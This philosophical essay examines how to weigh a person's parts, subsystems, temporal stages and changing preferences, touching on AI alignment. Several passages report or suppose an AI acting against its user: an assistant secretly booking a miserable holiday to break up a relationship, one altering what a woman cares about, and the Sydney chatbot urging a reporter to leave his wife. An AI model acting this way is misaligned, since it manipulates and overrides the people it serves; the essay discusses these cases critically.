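Counting every part once would affect comparisons between species most. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, examines a version of the idea about parts that have their own feelings. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If the number of conscious parts is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has roughly 400 times as many as a chicken. If all of these parts also hurt whenever the whole animal does, relieving a person's pain could be 400 times as important as relieving similar pain in a chicken.

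Even someone who doubts that brains have conscious parts might have to take the possibility seriously. The argument that they do has two premises. One is that some groups of neurons would be conscious if they worked in isolation, and the other is that they would remain conscious as part of a larger conscious system. Suppose we give each premise an independent 20 per cent chance of being true. The chance that both are true is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they are, a human counts for about 390 chickens, and if not, for one. The expected ratio is therefore 0.04 × 390 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

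Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on this argument because they think its premises are much less likely than that. Under functionalism, a common theory of consciousness, a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to behaviour and to other mental states. Few groups of neurons inside a brain are likely to have those relationships. The argument also doesn't reliably favour humans. If a theory implies that small groups of neurons are conscious, it probably implies that tiny animals are too. A typical human body carries around two million mites, which together have perhaps 1 per cent as many neurons as a human brain, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants.

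Better-known candidates for divided minds don't provide much support either. In a companion post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the writer gives no more than a 10 per cent chance that there are several subjects in a person with a split brain, in whom surgeons have largely disconnected the two halves of the brain, and a 2.5 per cent chance that an octopus has one subject in its central brain and one in each arm. These estimates concern consciousness, though, so someone who thinks a part can have preferences without feeling anything could accept them all and still count a great many parts.

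One could also count both the person and her parts. In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik (2015) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the people of China use radios to imitate the neurons of a single brain. If the network is conscious, there are at least two levels of minds, because the people in it are still conscious. Tomasik thinks it would be wrong to ignore either level. But if the network counts, it is hard to say why the same network without one unimportant member shouldn't count as well.

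Including every possible group of parts has absurd results. Suppose a person has *n* parts, and each group wants whatever its members want in total. Each part belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, including the one in which it is alone, because each of the other *n* − 1 parts can be in or out. Its wishes therefore count 2ⁿ⁻¹ times, which is 4 times for someone with three parts and 512 times for someone with ten.

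Tomasik provisionally picks out the most obvious levels of organisation, divides each level into the most unified systems, weights these by how sentient they seem, and adds them up. He calls this "hacky" and admits that the result depends on how many levels we recognise. Suppose that subpersonalities count in addition to the person, and that their wishes add up to hers. If everyone is counted at both levels, everyone's weight doubles, so people's relative weights stay the same. But if therapists have identified subpersonalities only in their own patients, only those patients count twice.

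### Harsanyi's theorem inside one person

We can also apply Harsanyi's theorem to a single person, with her parts as the group and the whole person as society. If the parts and the person meet the theorem's conditions, which require the person herself to be consistent, her utility is a weighted sum of her parts' utilities.

A related result doesn't require the person to be consistent already. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay that credits the result to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers someone with several values, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. A policy is a plan for the rest of her life, and each value *V*ₖ gives every policy a score. For any two policies, she can also use a weighted coin to choose between them, which gives an average of their scores on every value. The theorem states that if no other policy does better by one of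 her values without doing worse by another, there are weights *c*ₖ, none of them negative, such that her policy maximises:

*c*₁*V*₁ + *c*₂*V*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*V*ₙ

Suppose a novelist gives up an hour with her children on Mondays to write two pages, but refuses to give up an hour on Fridays, when she could write five. Writing on Fridays instead would give her three more pages a week and just as much time with her children. She can avoid this loss by always trading hours for pages at the same rate, the ratio of the two weights. Both her love for her children and her ambition can benefit, so people's parts have a reason to settle on a weighted sum even if they don't begin with one.

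The theorem doesn't determine which rate she should choose. She could value an hour at one page or at ten without wasting anything. The weights that would improve on her present policy also depend on her beliefs, so the weights that look best may change from one day to the next, and it is unclear which day's beliefs she should use.

In a discussion below the essay, one commenter objected that a person can avoid waste in each decision without having any fixed weights. Bargaining is an example. Suppose the novelist's ambition and her love for her children can each gain up to 10 units from a free week, depending on how she divides it. The Nash product, which multiplies the two gains, is highest when she splits the week equally. This is consistent with equal weights. Now a publisher makes an offer that raises the most her ambition could gain to 40. If she devotes a share *s* of the week to writing,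 the product is:

40*s* × 10(1 − *s*)

It is still highest when *s* is ½. But with equal weights, the total is now highest, at 40, when she writes all week. An equal split is consistent only with weighting a unit of love four times as heavily as a unit of ambition. If her parts bargain in this way, their weights depend on the options available, so no single set of weights describes her.

Defenders of the theorem replied that fixed weights would serve both values better on average over all the choices she expects to face. That is true if she can commit to a policy in advance. If she can't, the bargain may describe her better.

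### Vetoes, commitments and beliefs

Harsanyi's conditions also fail inside many people, because parts with vetoes make a person's preferences incomplete. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, prove that there may then be a set of weightings, and that the group prefers one option to another only when every weighting in the set ranks it higher. The diner who won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni is the extreme case. Pepperoni scores *w*, the weight of the part of him that likes it, and mushroom scores 1 − *w*, the weight of the part that likes mushroom. His set includes every *w* from 0 to 1, so different weightings rank the pizzas differently. Counting the parts could still favour one pizza if we fixed *w*, but the diner's psychology doesn't determine its value.

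Absolute commitments violate the continuity axiom. Tomasik imagines someone who would refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. Suppose we represent her preferences by giving the torture a very large negative value, −*c*, and some benefit a value *g*. If the chance of torture is smaller than *g*/*c*, the expected loss is less than *g*, so maximising expected value means taking the risk. If she would refuse however small the chance, no finite *c* is large enough. An infinite *c* would represent her correctly, but it would outweigh everyone else's wishes when we added them up.

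Counting this person's parts makes her easier to include in a total. Tomasik suggests that her brain's aversion to torture is not infinitely stronger than its attraction to bliss, so counting its components would give a finite answer. He is reluctant to rely on this completely, because she may still refuse to accept torture for any amount of bliss after hearing the explanation. He would treat her preference as finite but so strong that only vast amounts of pleasure could outweigh it. This is a compromise between the two ways of counting, and neither determines how much pleasure would be enough.

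Parts may also disagree about the facts. A nervous traveller might insist that flying is perfectly safe while a part of her reacts as if the plane will probably crash. Harsanyi's conditions then conflict for parts as they do for people. Critch's solution of shifting weight to whoever predicts best would gradually reduce the weight of the fearful part. That may be no loss if the fear is only a bad forecast. But the same part might also contain her wish to see her children grow up, and that wish doesn't deserve less weight because the part predicts badly.

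### Three meanings of "what she wants"

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, who write about making artificial intelligence do "what people want", find similar problems in that phrase. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), they propose a simple model of a person as a set of parts with different goals, a picture of the world that the parts share, and an aggregation rule that turns the parts' wishes into actions. "What a person wants" could mean the output of this rule, what the individual parts want, or the output of a better rule that leaves no way to help one part without harming another.

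A helper who follows the output of a person's aggregation rule can neglect or even damage her parts. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to make her more productive at work. Her friends, family, sport and art all compete with work, so the assistant could do as she asks by making her care less about them. One can reply that her request is only one output of the rule. If the assistant asked whether she wanted to stop caring about her family, she would say no, and a good helper should follow that answer too. But that answer protects her only if the assistant asks before it changes her.

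A helper who tries to satisfy a person's parts directly can override the person's own way of settling disagreements among them. In another of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, a woman asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid to live alone, and that after enough reflection she would want to leave. So it books a horrible holiday to provoke the quarrel that will end the relationship. Even if its prediction is correct, she hasn't yet done that reflection, and some of her parts may want her to reach the decision herself.

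A rule that leaves no part worse off would avoid both mistakes, but such improvements are not always possible. In Lee and colleagues' model, a part gains from joining a group if the group's probabilities favour the outcomes that part likes more than its own probabilities did. They prove that with only two possible outcomes, their way of combining agents can never benefit one of two disagreeing parts without harming the other. Suppose one part gives X a probability of 80 per cent and the other gives it 60 per cent. With equal weights, the combined figure is about 71 per cent, so the part that started at 60 gains and the part that started at 80 loses.

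With three outcomes, both parts can gain. Suppose both give the same favourite 90 per cent, but one gives the other two outcomes 7 and 3 per cent while its partner gives them 3 and 7. Combining them gives the favourite about 90.8 per cent and the other outcomes about 4.6 per cent each. The model measures how well off a part is by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens, and by this measure both are slightly better off. The measure comes from neural network training, so it may not match the strength of a human motive. But the example illustrates why a choice between smoking and not smoking is harder to settle amicably than a choice with a compromise that both sides already like.

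Giving the parts more time and intelligence to negotiate might produce new compromises, but Kulveit and Hadshar worry that it would also change the balance between the parts. A craving for sugar is easy to understand, but a wish to be a good parent may take years of thought to work out. If influence depends on how much thinking each part can do, simple wishes may have an advantage. They call Critch's solution "somewhat cruel" for the same reason, since a part that spends effort working out what it values will have less left for making predictions.

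Asking which preferences the person wants to have doesn't necessarily give a single answer either. A smoker who dislikes her craving could be at peace with herself if she lost it or if she stopped minding it. Both states are stable, because in each her preferences agree with her preferences about them. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that people have many such stable states, perhaps infinitely many.

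If we don't decide which of these things to count, we can easily claim success. When Microsoft's chatbot Sydney professed its love for a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife, most people thought it had gone badly wrong. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter presumably wanted to stay married but also wanted a shocking story, which he got. They argue that if the wants to be satisfied are left vague, almost any behaviour can be said to satisfy some of them. They don't conclude that Sydney behaved well.

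### Neural authoritarianism

Tomasik recognises that counting parts directly could justify overruling people for the sake of their own neurons, which he calls neural authoritarianism. Suppose we could see that a woman's neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park, but she doesn't want to be kicked. Tomasik feels that forcing her would be wrong because it would violate her liberty, but he also feels sorry for the "powerless neurons" that will miss the rides. He is more inclined to intervene in the reverse case, where she would accept the kick but her neurons would dislike it more than they would enjoy the park.

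| | Counting the person | Counting her parts | Tomasik's inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses the kick, but her neurons would accept it | No kick | Kick | No kick |
| She accepts the kick, but her neurons would refuse it | Kick | No kick | No kick |

Neither count matches his reactions to both cases. He sides with the woman in one and with her neurons in the other, and both times nobody gets kicked. This suggests he is responding to something else, such as a special objection to causing pain, or a belief that a kick is justified only if both the woman and her neurons agree to it.

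Counting the parts might still protect her in the original case, if her parts care about being forced. Suppose the kick is worth −30 to them and the park is worth 50, for a net gain of 20. If being held down and kicked against her will is worth another −40, the total becomes −20, and maximising it means leaving her alone. But this protection depends on the numbers. If the park were worth 100, the total would be 30, and maximising it would mean kicking her.

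Tomasik offers two practical replies. First, we have little reason to think that our guesses about someone's neurons are more accurate than her own judgement, and they could easily be less accurate. Second, people would resent such control, and it would give authoritarian leaders an excuse to abuse their power. He therefore agrees with a participant in an online discussion that we should usually err on the side of personal freedom. He also mentions the milder option of using psychology to nudge people towards better choices without removing alternatives. In most real cases, he expects people's choices to be close to what their neurons favour.

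These are good reasons not to kick people, but they don't show that it would be wrong to kick the woman if we were certain about her neurons and nobody else would ever find out. The reply about accuracy would also weaken as brain scanning improved. Someone who thinks she is entitled to refuse even then must hold that her refusal has authority that doesn't come from the number or strength of the parts of her that support it.

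## Is it a moral mistake to treat a person as a collection of parts?

The woman who refuses the kick seems entitled to refuse it, whatever her neurons would accept. Critics of utilitarianism have long argued that people have a similar right against each other because of the separateness of persons, the claim that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another, since each person has only their own life. On this view, utilitarians wrongly treat many people as if they were one. Someone who counts the preferences of a person's parts may be making the opposite mistake.

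### Rawls and Nozick

A woman who spends an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache is sensible, because she is the one who will benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this kind of choice from one person to a whole society, letting one citizen suffer for another's larger gain as if both belonged to a single life. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick made a related complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that someone used for another person's benefit gets nothing to balance his sacrifice, and "his is the only life he has".

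Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that the objection can mean several things. Rawls's wording suggests that he objects to merging people, since he describes an argument that starts with one person's prudence and then imagines society as one big person. Hare's reasoning about the midnight trumpet comes close to merging people, because the player imagines having his neighbours' wants and weighs them all as if they were his own. Hare denied that this ignores the separateness of persons. In his view, equal concern for people just means giving their interests equal weight, which is also how a prudent person treats his own interests at different times. Many arguments for utilitarianism don't merge people. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, gives each person a separate utility function. So the complaint about merging may defeat one argument for utilitarianism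 without showing that utilitarians reach the wrong conclusions.

Nozick objects that a person we sacrifice for others gets nothing in return, whereas the dentist's patient is compensated for her pain. Utilitarians can agree, and add that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. A man who demands a veto over every policy that leaves him worse off assumes that those people's lives should not matter to him. Few critics would grant him that veto. Anyone who supports taxing high earners to help the poor accepts that one person may be made worse off to help another, and the philosopher David Brink notes that Rawls's own principles often require uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. This shows that a policy can be right even if it leaves some people uncompensated, though compensation may still matter.

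Critics also complain that utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers of value, so that losing one person doesn't matter if another holds the same value. Suppose Connie has two poison victims and enough antivenom for one. If she feels as indifferent as someone choosing between a $20 note and two tens, she has missed something important. Chappell replies that a utilitarian can value each person separately. On this view, Connie should feel torn because she has a distinct reason to save each victim, and she should regret the death of the one she doesn't save. An art lover might likewise smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still mourn the one she lost. This reply changes what Connie should feel but not what she should do, so it won't satisfy a critic who thinks that utilitarians make the wrong choices.

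Some critics object to adding up benefits at all. T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is injured in a television station's transmitter room, and that we can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Most people would help Jones, however many viewers were enjoying the match. Derek Parfit suggested that we may be giving priority to Jones because he is so badly off, rather than refusing to add up the viewers' enjoyment.

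Parfit also argued that refusing to add up small benefits across people can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that, for each person in a community of 1,051,201, we can give either that person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. Always choosing the year gives everyone one more year, while always choosing the minute gives everyone 1,051,200 more minutes, which is two years. A critic might still refuse to add up the minutes when the choice arises only once. Chappell and Meissner answer that giving everyone a minute is worth as much the first time as the millionth.

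### When the person drops out of the table

These replies assume that the individuals whose gains and losses we add up are people. A utilitarian who asks one person to accept a loss for another's sake can say that the other person also has only one life. The utilitarian can't say this about a smoker's craving, which has no life of its own. When the smoker quits, hardly anyone would think we should mourn her craving for its own sake, as Connie should mourn the person she didn't save.

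Counting each part of a person separately also leaves out the person who could be compensated. We normally justify a smoker's discomfort in quitting by saying that she will be healthier later. But if we count her craving and her resolution and not her, then the craving loses and the resolution gains, which looks like one person benefiting at another's expense. A defender can consistently reply that compensation was never necessary, either between people or between parts, but this removes the usual explanation of why self-control is more acceptable than exploitation.

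Treating a person as a collection of parts also makes it harder to help the worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben have four equally strong motives each, and a planner can satisfy only four of the eight. To give priority to those who have less, she takes the square root of each holder's total and adds the results.

| | All of Ana's, none of Ben's | Two of each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4 | 4 |
| Each person is a holder | √4 + √0 = 2 | √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83 |
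| Each motive is a holder | 4 | 4 |

If the holders are people, the even split scores higher. If they are motives, each has a total of either 1 or 0, and taking the square root changes neither number, so the plans tie. They also tie under a plain utilitarian sum. But someone who adds up people's satisfaction can choose to prioritise Ben, while someone who counts only motives cannot take into account that all four unsatisfied motives are his.

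### Parfit's two lessons

Parfit thought that people exaggerate how deeply a life is unified. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he defended reductionism, the view that a person's existence just consists in a body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and other events. On this view, these events don't belong to a soul or any other separate thing. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, describes two psychological relations that connect the series. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories and intentions. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of eighty can be continuous with a girl of ten whom she barely remembers.

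In one of Parfit's imaginary cases, a man is fatally injured, and his two identical brothers have healthy bodies but no brains. Surgeons put one half of the man's brain into each brother's body. Each survivor has the man's character and intentions and seems to remember his life. They are apparently two different people, so it is hard to see how both could be him, but each has almost everything we hope for when we hope to survive. Parfit concluded that these psychological relations, rather than identity itself, matter in survival.

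This view could support two conclusions about fairness. First, the boundaries between lives may matter less than Rawls and Nozick assumed. If no deep fact unites the moments of one life, it matters less that none unites two different lives. Tomasik goes further and holds that, once we stop believing in souls, we can see that minds blur together into a single fuzzy whole. Second, the stages of one life may be more like separate people than we thought, so principles of fair distribution should apply among them too.

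Parfit imagines imposing a hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit in adulthood or for the similar benefit of the child's younger brother. Most people think only the second could be unfair to the child. But helping the brother is less unfair than it seems if boundaries between lives matter less, and even helping the child's future self may be somewhat unfair if fairness applies within a life. Parfit thought we might accept both points, and so apply principles of fairness more widely but give them less weight. If we gave them no weight, we would simply add up benefits, as utilitarians do. But a reductionist could also give these principles full weight, even within a life, and object when someone makes her thirties miserable to pay for a luxurious old age.

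Sebo treats a person's day self and night self as separate units of moral concern, and thinks this changes the morality of self-binding, in which people restrict their own later choices. On this view, a drinker who locks away the whisky in the morning is restricting her night self, to whom she may owe justice. Sebo admits that such conclusions are revisionary but finds them plausible.

Reductionism gives less support to counting a person's motives, because those motives may be more like the bricks in a wall, which want nothing, than the citizens of a nation, who want things. A reductionist can also accept Korsgaard's argument that a person has to act as one agent, since the argument doesn't assume that people have souls.

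### Would a visit to the dentist wrong anyone?

Some philosophers think that people extend through time much as they extend through space. On this view, if a man spends the morning in his flat and the afternoon in the library, one part of him is in the flat and another in the library. He also has longer parts, such as one that begins at birth and ends on his fortieth birthday. Such a part is like a person but doesn't last as long as he does. Mark Johnston calls these parts personites, and Eric Olson calls them subpersons. They are stretches of a life rather than motives or brain systems, but the argument for counting them is similar.

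Imagine a woman who dies on her fortieth birthday and another who lives through exactly the same forty years and then forty more. The first woman clearly has moral standing. The second woman's first forty years make up a personite that is physically and mentally identical to the first woman. If moral standing depends only on what something is like in itself, and not on what comes afterwards, the personite has moral standing too.

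This has bizarre consequences. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* gives the example of a personite that ends on the day of a visit to the dentist, so it suffers the pain but never gets the benefit. A child who says homework isn't fair may be right, and putting an obese dog on a diet becomes morally problematic. In an example Kowalczyk adapts from Johnston, Mark finds a month-long Hungarian course very hard, but enjoys talking to people in Budapest afterwards. Many of his personites study but end before the trip. It would be wrong to force other people to work for a month to improve a holiday, and Mark seems to be doing something similar to his personites. Johnston takes the absurdity of such conclusions as evidence against any picture of the world that includes personites.

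Counting every personite could also give some years more weight than others. Suppose we divide a life of 80 years into single years and count every unbroken run of them, including the whole life. A pain in year *k* belongs to every run that starts in or before that year and ends in or after it. There are *k* × (81 − *k*) such runs, which is 80 for the first year and 40 × 41 = 1,640 for the fortieth. The same pain would count about twenty times as much in middle age as in infancy.

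One could deny that personites exist by holding that a person is wholly present at every moment of her life and has no parts in time. Johnston thinks this won't help people who reject souls. He argues that another community could use its word for "person" for something that ends sooner than a person does, and reductionists would have no grounds to call this a mistake. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* replies with the example of the Grote Professor at University College London. People could speak of the Professor as a single being who was Canadian from 1988 to 1998, didn't exist while the post was vacant, and is now British. This might be a good way of speaking, but it wouldn't mean that the Professor and the person holding the post were two separate thinkers.

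Kowalczyk offers a different reply, using a cat called Tibbles. All of Tibbles except his tail is just like a complete cat without a tail. But Tibbles's owner has only one cat, so something just like a cat apparently need not be a cat if it is part of a larger one. Similarly, something just like a person need not have moral standing if it is part of something that does. Kowalczyk's principle still allows one being with moral standing to exist inside another, but to show that the smaller one has moral standing, we would need better evidence than its resemblance to something that could live alone.

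Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, gives a rejoinder based on the work of Trenton Merricks. Dietz asks why we should care if the only thing that stops a personite from being conscious is that it is part of a longer-lived conscious being. Dietz also points out that we sometimes find it natural to treat a person's earlier and later selves as separate agents. For example, a time traveller who met her younger self could play a two-player card game with her.

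Kowalczyk thinks that even if personites matter, we could keep much of ordinary ethics by basing it on psychological continuity. A later benefit could compensate for an earlier burden if its recipient were psychologically continuous with whoever bore the burden, even if the two were not the same being. Mark's holiday would then compensate the personites who studied for it. Johnston objects that this favours persons, because they enjoy their own rewards while personites are compensated only by rewards that go to somebody else. Kowalczyk answers with the example of a man whose memory and character change greatly around the age of forty. The man saved hard in his twenties and can take one month's holiday at 35 or two months at 45. If compensation depends on the *strength* of psychological connections, the shorter holiday may be the better reward for his younger self, even though the man gets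 less holiday overall.

Counting preferences may reduce the problem further. A personite that ends just before Mark's trip shares his hope that it will go well, and the trip can fulfil that hope after the personite has gone. Similarly, a mason who carves stone for a cathedral he won't live to see is not a victim if he wants the cathedral built. This also fits Brink's description of a person's successive selves, who cooperate on long projects much as people do in groups. But Mark wants to enjoy Budapest himself. When he thinks "I", the personite has the same thought, and its wish goes unfulfilled if that "I" refers to the personite rather than to Mark.

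Kowalczyk is more worried by a problem that would exist even without personites: explaining why it matters whether a burden and its compensation fall within one person's life rather than within some other collection of moments. Believing in souls doesn't help, because we could still ask why it matters that the same soul receives both. He considers Johnston's answer that persons deserve respect because they reflect on their lives and feel they must shape them according to their own idea of the good. People seem to feel this about their whole lives, not about arbitrary stretches of them. Kowalczyk isn't sure this answer is right. If it is, it also gives us a reason to respect the smoker that doesn't apply to her craving.

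### Conscious parts and shared pains

The arguments for conscious subsystems in the brain and for personites both rely on the inference that something matters as part of a larger being because it would matter on its own. Kowalczyk's reply about Tibbles therefore challenges both.

A calculation by Fischer and colleagues shows how little the person might count if such subsystems existed. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. If every group of 10,000 neurons in a human brain were conscious, the brain would contain 8.6 million conscious subsystems. Suppose we give a 5 per cent chance to each of the argument's two premises, and to the further claim that the brain divides into conscious groups of this size. The expected number of conscious subjects in the brain is then about:

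0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 8,600,000 + 1 = 1,076

If each part of a person counts separately, the person who has a name and can tell us how she feels is only one of many subjects to consider. Her grief after losing a friend might depend on her whole brain working together, while thousands of its subsystems had simpler feelings at the same time. Unless her grief were far more intense than those feelings, it would hardly affect the total.

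Fischer and colleagues think that people who expect brains to contain many conscious subsystems often misread theories of consciousness. Scientists usually test these theories by finding which brain activity accompanies people's reports of their experiences. A reliable match doesn't show that the same activity is conscious in a group of neurons that can't report anything. Even if the subsystems are conscious, they might not feel good or bad, or we might have no idea which of our actions please them. Someone could also invent an opposite theory, on which smaller brains have *more* intense feelings because they lack the resources to moderate them. We have so little evidence to decide between such theories that a small change of opinion could reverse our view of what to do.

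If a brain and its parts can both be conscious, we also need to know whether a pain they share counts once or twice. It counts twice if we count subjects and once if we count experiences. Suppose two friends share all the sensations of a single left hand, and a hammer hits it. Both are in agony, so it seems unfair to count the pain only once. But counting subjects can also have absurd results. A person would still be conscious if she lost any one brain cell, so perhaps her brain contains billions of overlapping conscious subjects, each missing a different cell. A larger brain would contain more of these subjects, but hitting a man's hand doesn't seem worse just because his brain is larger.

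One solution is to count experiences but judge how good or bad each one is by its place in a whole mind. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, seem to share some sensations. Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she wasn't eating any. The taste may be a single experience that is pleasant as part of Krista's mind and unpleasant as part of Tatiana's. The friends' shared sensation can likewise cause each of them to suffer separately, because each has her own fears and plans. But the overlapping subjects in one brain share nearly everything, so their suffering counts about once.

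This approach suits preferences well, since how much satisfying a desire is worth to someone depends on what else she believes and wants. It also avoids counting a wish again for every group of parts that contains it. But if the smoker's craving matters only because of its place in her whole mental life, we can't work out its value separately and then add it to the value of her resolution. Tomasik's idea of giving extra weight to the brain's systems for pleasure and pain would face the same problem if a sensation's pleasantness depended on the rest of the mind. If we instead counted every wish without asking who has it, we would again be treating people as containers.

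### The separated novelist

Suppose a person's motives could be satisfied without her. The novelist who divides her week between writing and her children also wants solitude and travel. All four motives are equally strong, and because they compete for her time, each is only 60 per cent satisfied. A machine could put each motive into a separate being and give that being everything it wants, but the process would painlessly destroy the novelist. One being would write all day, another would look after the children, a third would live alone by the sea and the fourth would travel.

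Her motives now have a total satisfaction of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Separating them would raise the total to 4, so a component-level count favours using the machine, even though most people would say that doing so kills her.

A defender can deny that the machine satisfies the novelist's motives. She wants to write books and raise her children herself, and no separate being can do that for her. This reply may save her, but it means that we can't describe what her parts want without referring to the whole person. It also doesn't protect people when their motives don't refer to them. A craving may simply be a pull towards food, and a being with nothing but that craving could satisfy it completely.

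The defender could also count the novelist's wish to remain whole as a component. If that wish has strength *s* and each of the other four motives has strength 1, staying whole scores 2.4 + *s* and separation scores 4. Staying whole scores higher only if *s* is greater than 1.6. With ten other motives instead of four, *s* would have to be greater than 4, because each of the ten would gain 0.4 from separation. So the more things she cares about, the more strongly she must want to remain one person. Fixing her total weight at 1 would stop this threshold from rising, but the wish would still need more than two sevenths of that weight. And if the four new beings each counted as a person, together they would have four times her weight.

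We might refuse to count the new beings' satisfaction, because giving a new being what it wants doesn't make up for destroying an old one. We would then have to decide whether the being by the sea has the novelist's own wish for solitude or a new wish just like it. Counting satisfaction component by component was supposed to work without treating the person as the holder of her motives, but it would now require a theory of when a motive remains the same motive.

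A reductionist can object to the machine without believing in a deep self. When surgeons divide the injured man's brain, both survivors inherit nearly all his memories and intentions, whereas each of the novelist's four successors inherits only a fragment of hers. The connections between her motives disappear, and no successor ever has to choose between a chapter and an afternoon with the children. Someone who values these connections has a reason to keep her whole, but that reason doesn't come from adding up how satisfied her parts are.

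The machine could also work in reverse and merge Ana and Ben into one being with all their motives, each satisfied as well as before. If we counted only how well the parts' preferences were satisfied, we would find no loss, although there would be one person where there had been two. The machine would actually merge people, which Rawls accused utilitarians of doing in their reasoning.

Counting each person's overall preference protects the novelist better, because she prefers to stay whole. But if millions of readers wanted the books that the writing being would produce, their preferences could outweigh hers. A preference to stay whole also can't protect people who don't have one. Someone in despair may not care about surviving, and a small child has never thought about being taken apart, but using the machine on either of them still seems wrong.

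Protecting the novelist regardless of the total would require treating her refusal as a veto. Utilitarians don't give people a veto against each other, because they hold that the lives of those who would benefit matter just as much. They could still let her overrule her own motives, since a wish for solitude doesn't have a life of its own. But a utilitarian who accepts this reason no longer treats her motives as holders of preferences whose satisfaction matters independently of her.

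## Which preferences count when a person's preferences change over time?

Even if we count only one overall preference for each person, we have to decide which point in her life to take it from. A novelist may put her writing first at thirty, her children at forty and solitude at seventy, even though no one set out to change her. Satisfying one of these preferences may mean frustrating another.

### How stable are preferences?

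Some preferences don't seem to exist until somebody asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but then demanded a higher price for giving up the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. People probably think mainly about the odds when they choose and about the prizes when they name a price.

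How strongly people prefer things can be even less settled than how they rank them. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would pay that much for a cordless keyboard, and then give the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a simpler device, so their rankings made sense. This is a problem for adding up preferences, because the sum depends on how strong they are.

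In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so we shouldn't treat preferences as basic. They also think it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to follow a person's preferences once they change.

*Moral Change or Noise* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's moral preferences stay the same from one day to the next. In up to five sessions over about two weeks, participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who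 passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin each of the ten times she saw a pair would do so about 38 per cent of the time, so the participants weren't answering at random. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

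Some of this inconsistency occurred within a single session, so it isn't all change over time. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). The study covered days rather than decades, and the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions.

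Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral views and ignore changes caused by tiredness or wandering attention. We may not be able to tell these apart from people's choices alone. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have become tired of weighing eight features at once. Their later answers deserve more weight in the first case, and their earlier answers in the second. We would have to ask them for their reasons to know which happened.

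If a woman chooses the same patient eight times out of ten over two weeks, we can treat the other two choices as slips. But if she wanted one kind of life at twenty and wants another at sixty, neither preference has to be a slip, so we need a rule for deciding which to count.

### The roller coaster and the funeral

The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. By fifty he has lost interest in roller coasters, and hardly anyone would think we should put him on one for the boy's sake. But suppose a woman wants a plain funeral with no speeches all her adult life, and still wants it when she dies. Most people think her wish should count, even though she is dead by the time of the funeral and so, like the man at fifty, no longer wants what she once wanted.

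The simplest rule is to count only the preferences people have now. It gives the right answer for the man if "now" is his fiftieth birthday, but the wrong one if "now" is when he is six and his parents are deciding whether to book the ride. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) raises another difficulty. Suppose that today you want pushpin, a children's game, but from tomorrow you will want poetry for the rest of your life. Giving you a lifetime of pushpin because you want it today would be no kindness. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a pension scheme that offers Erik a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love such a trip now, but he probably won't at ninety.

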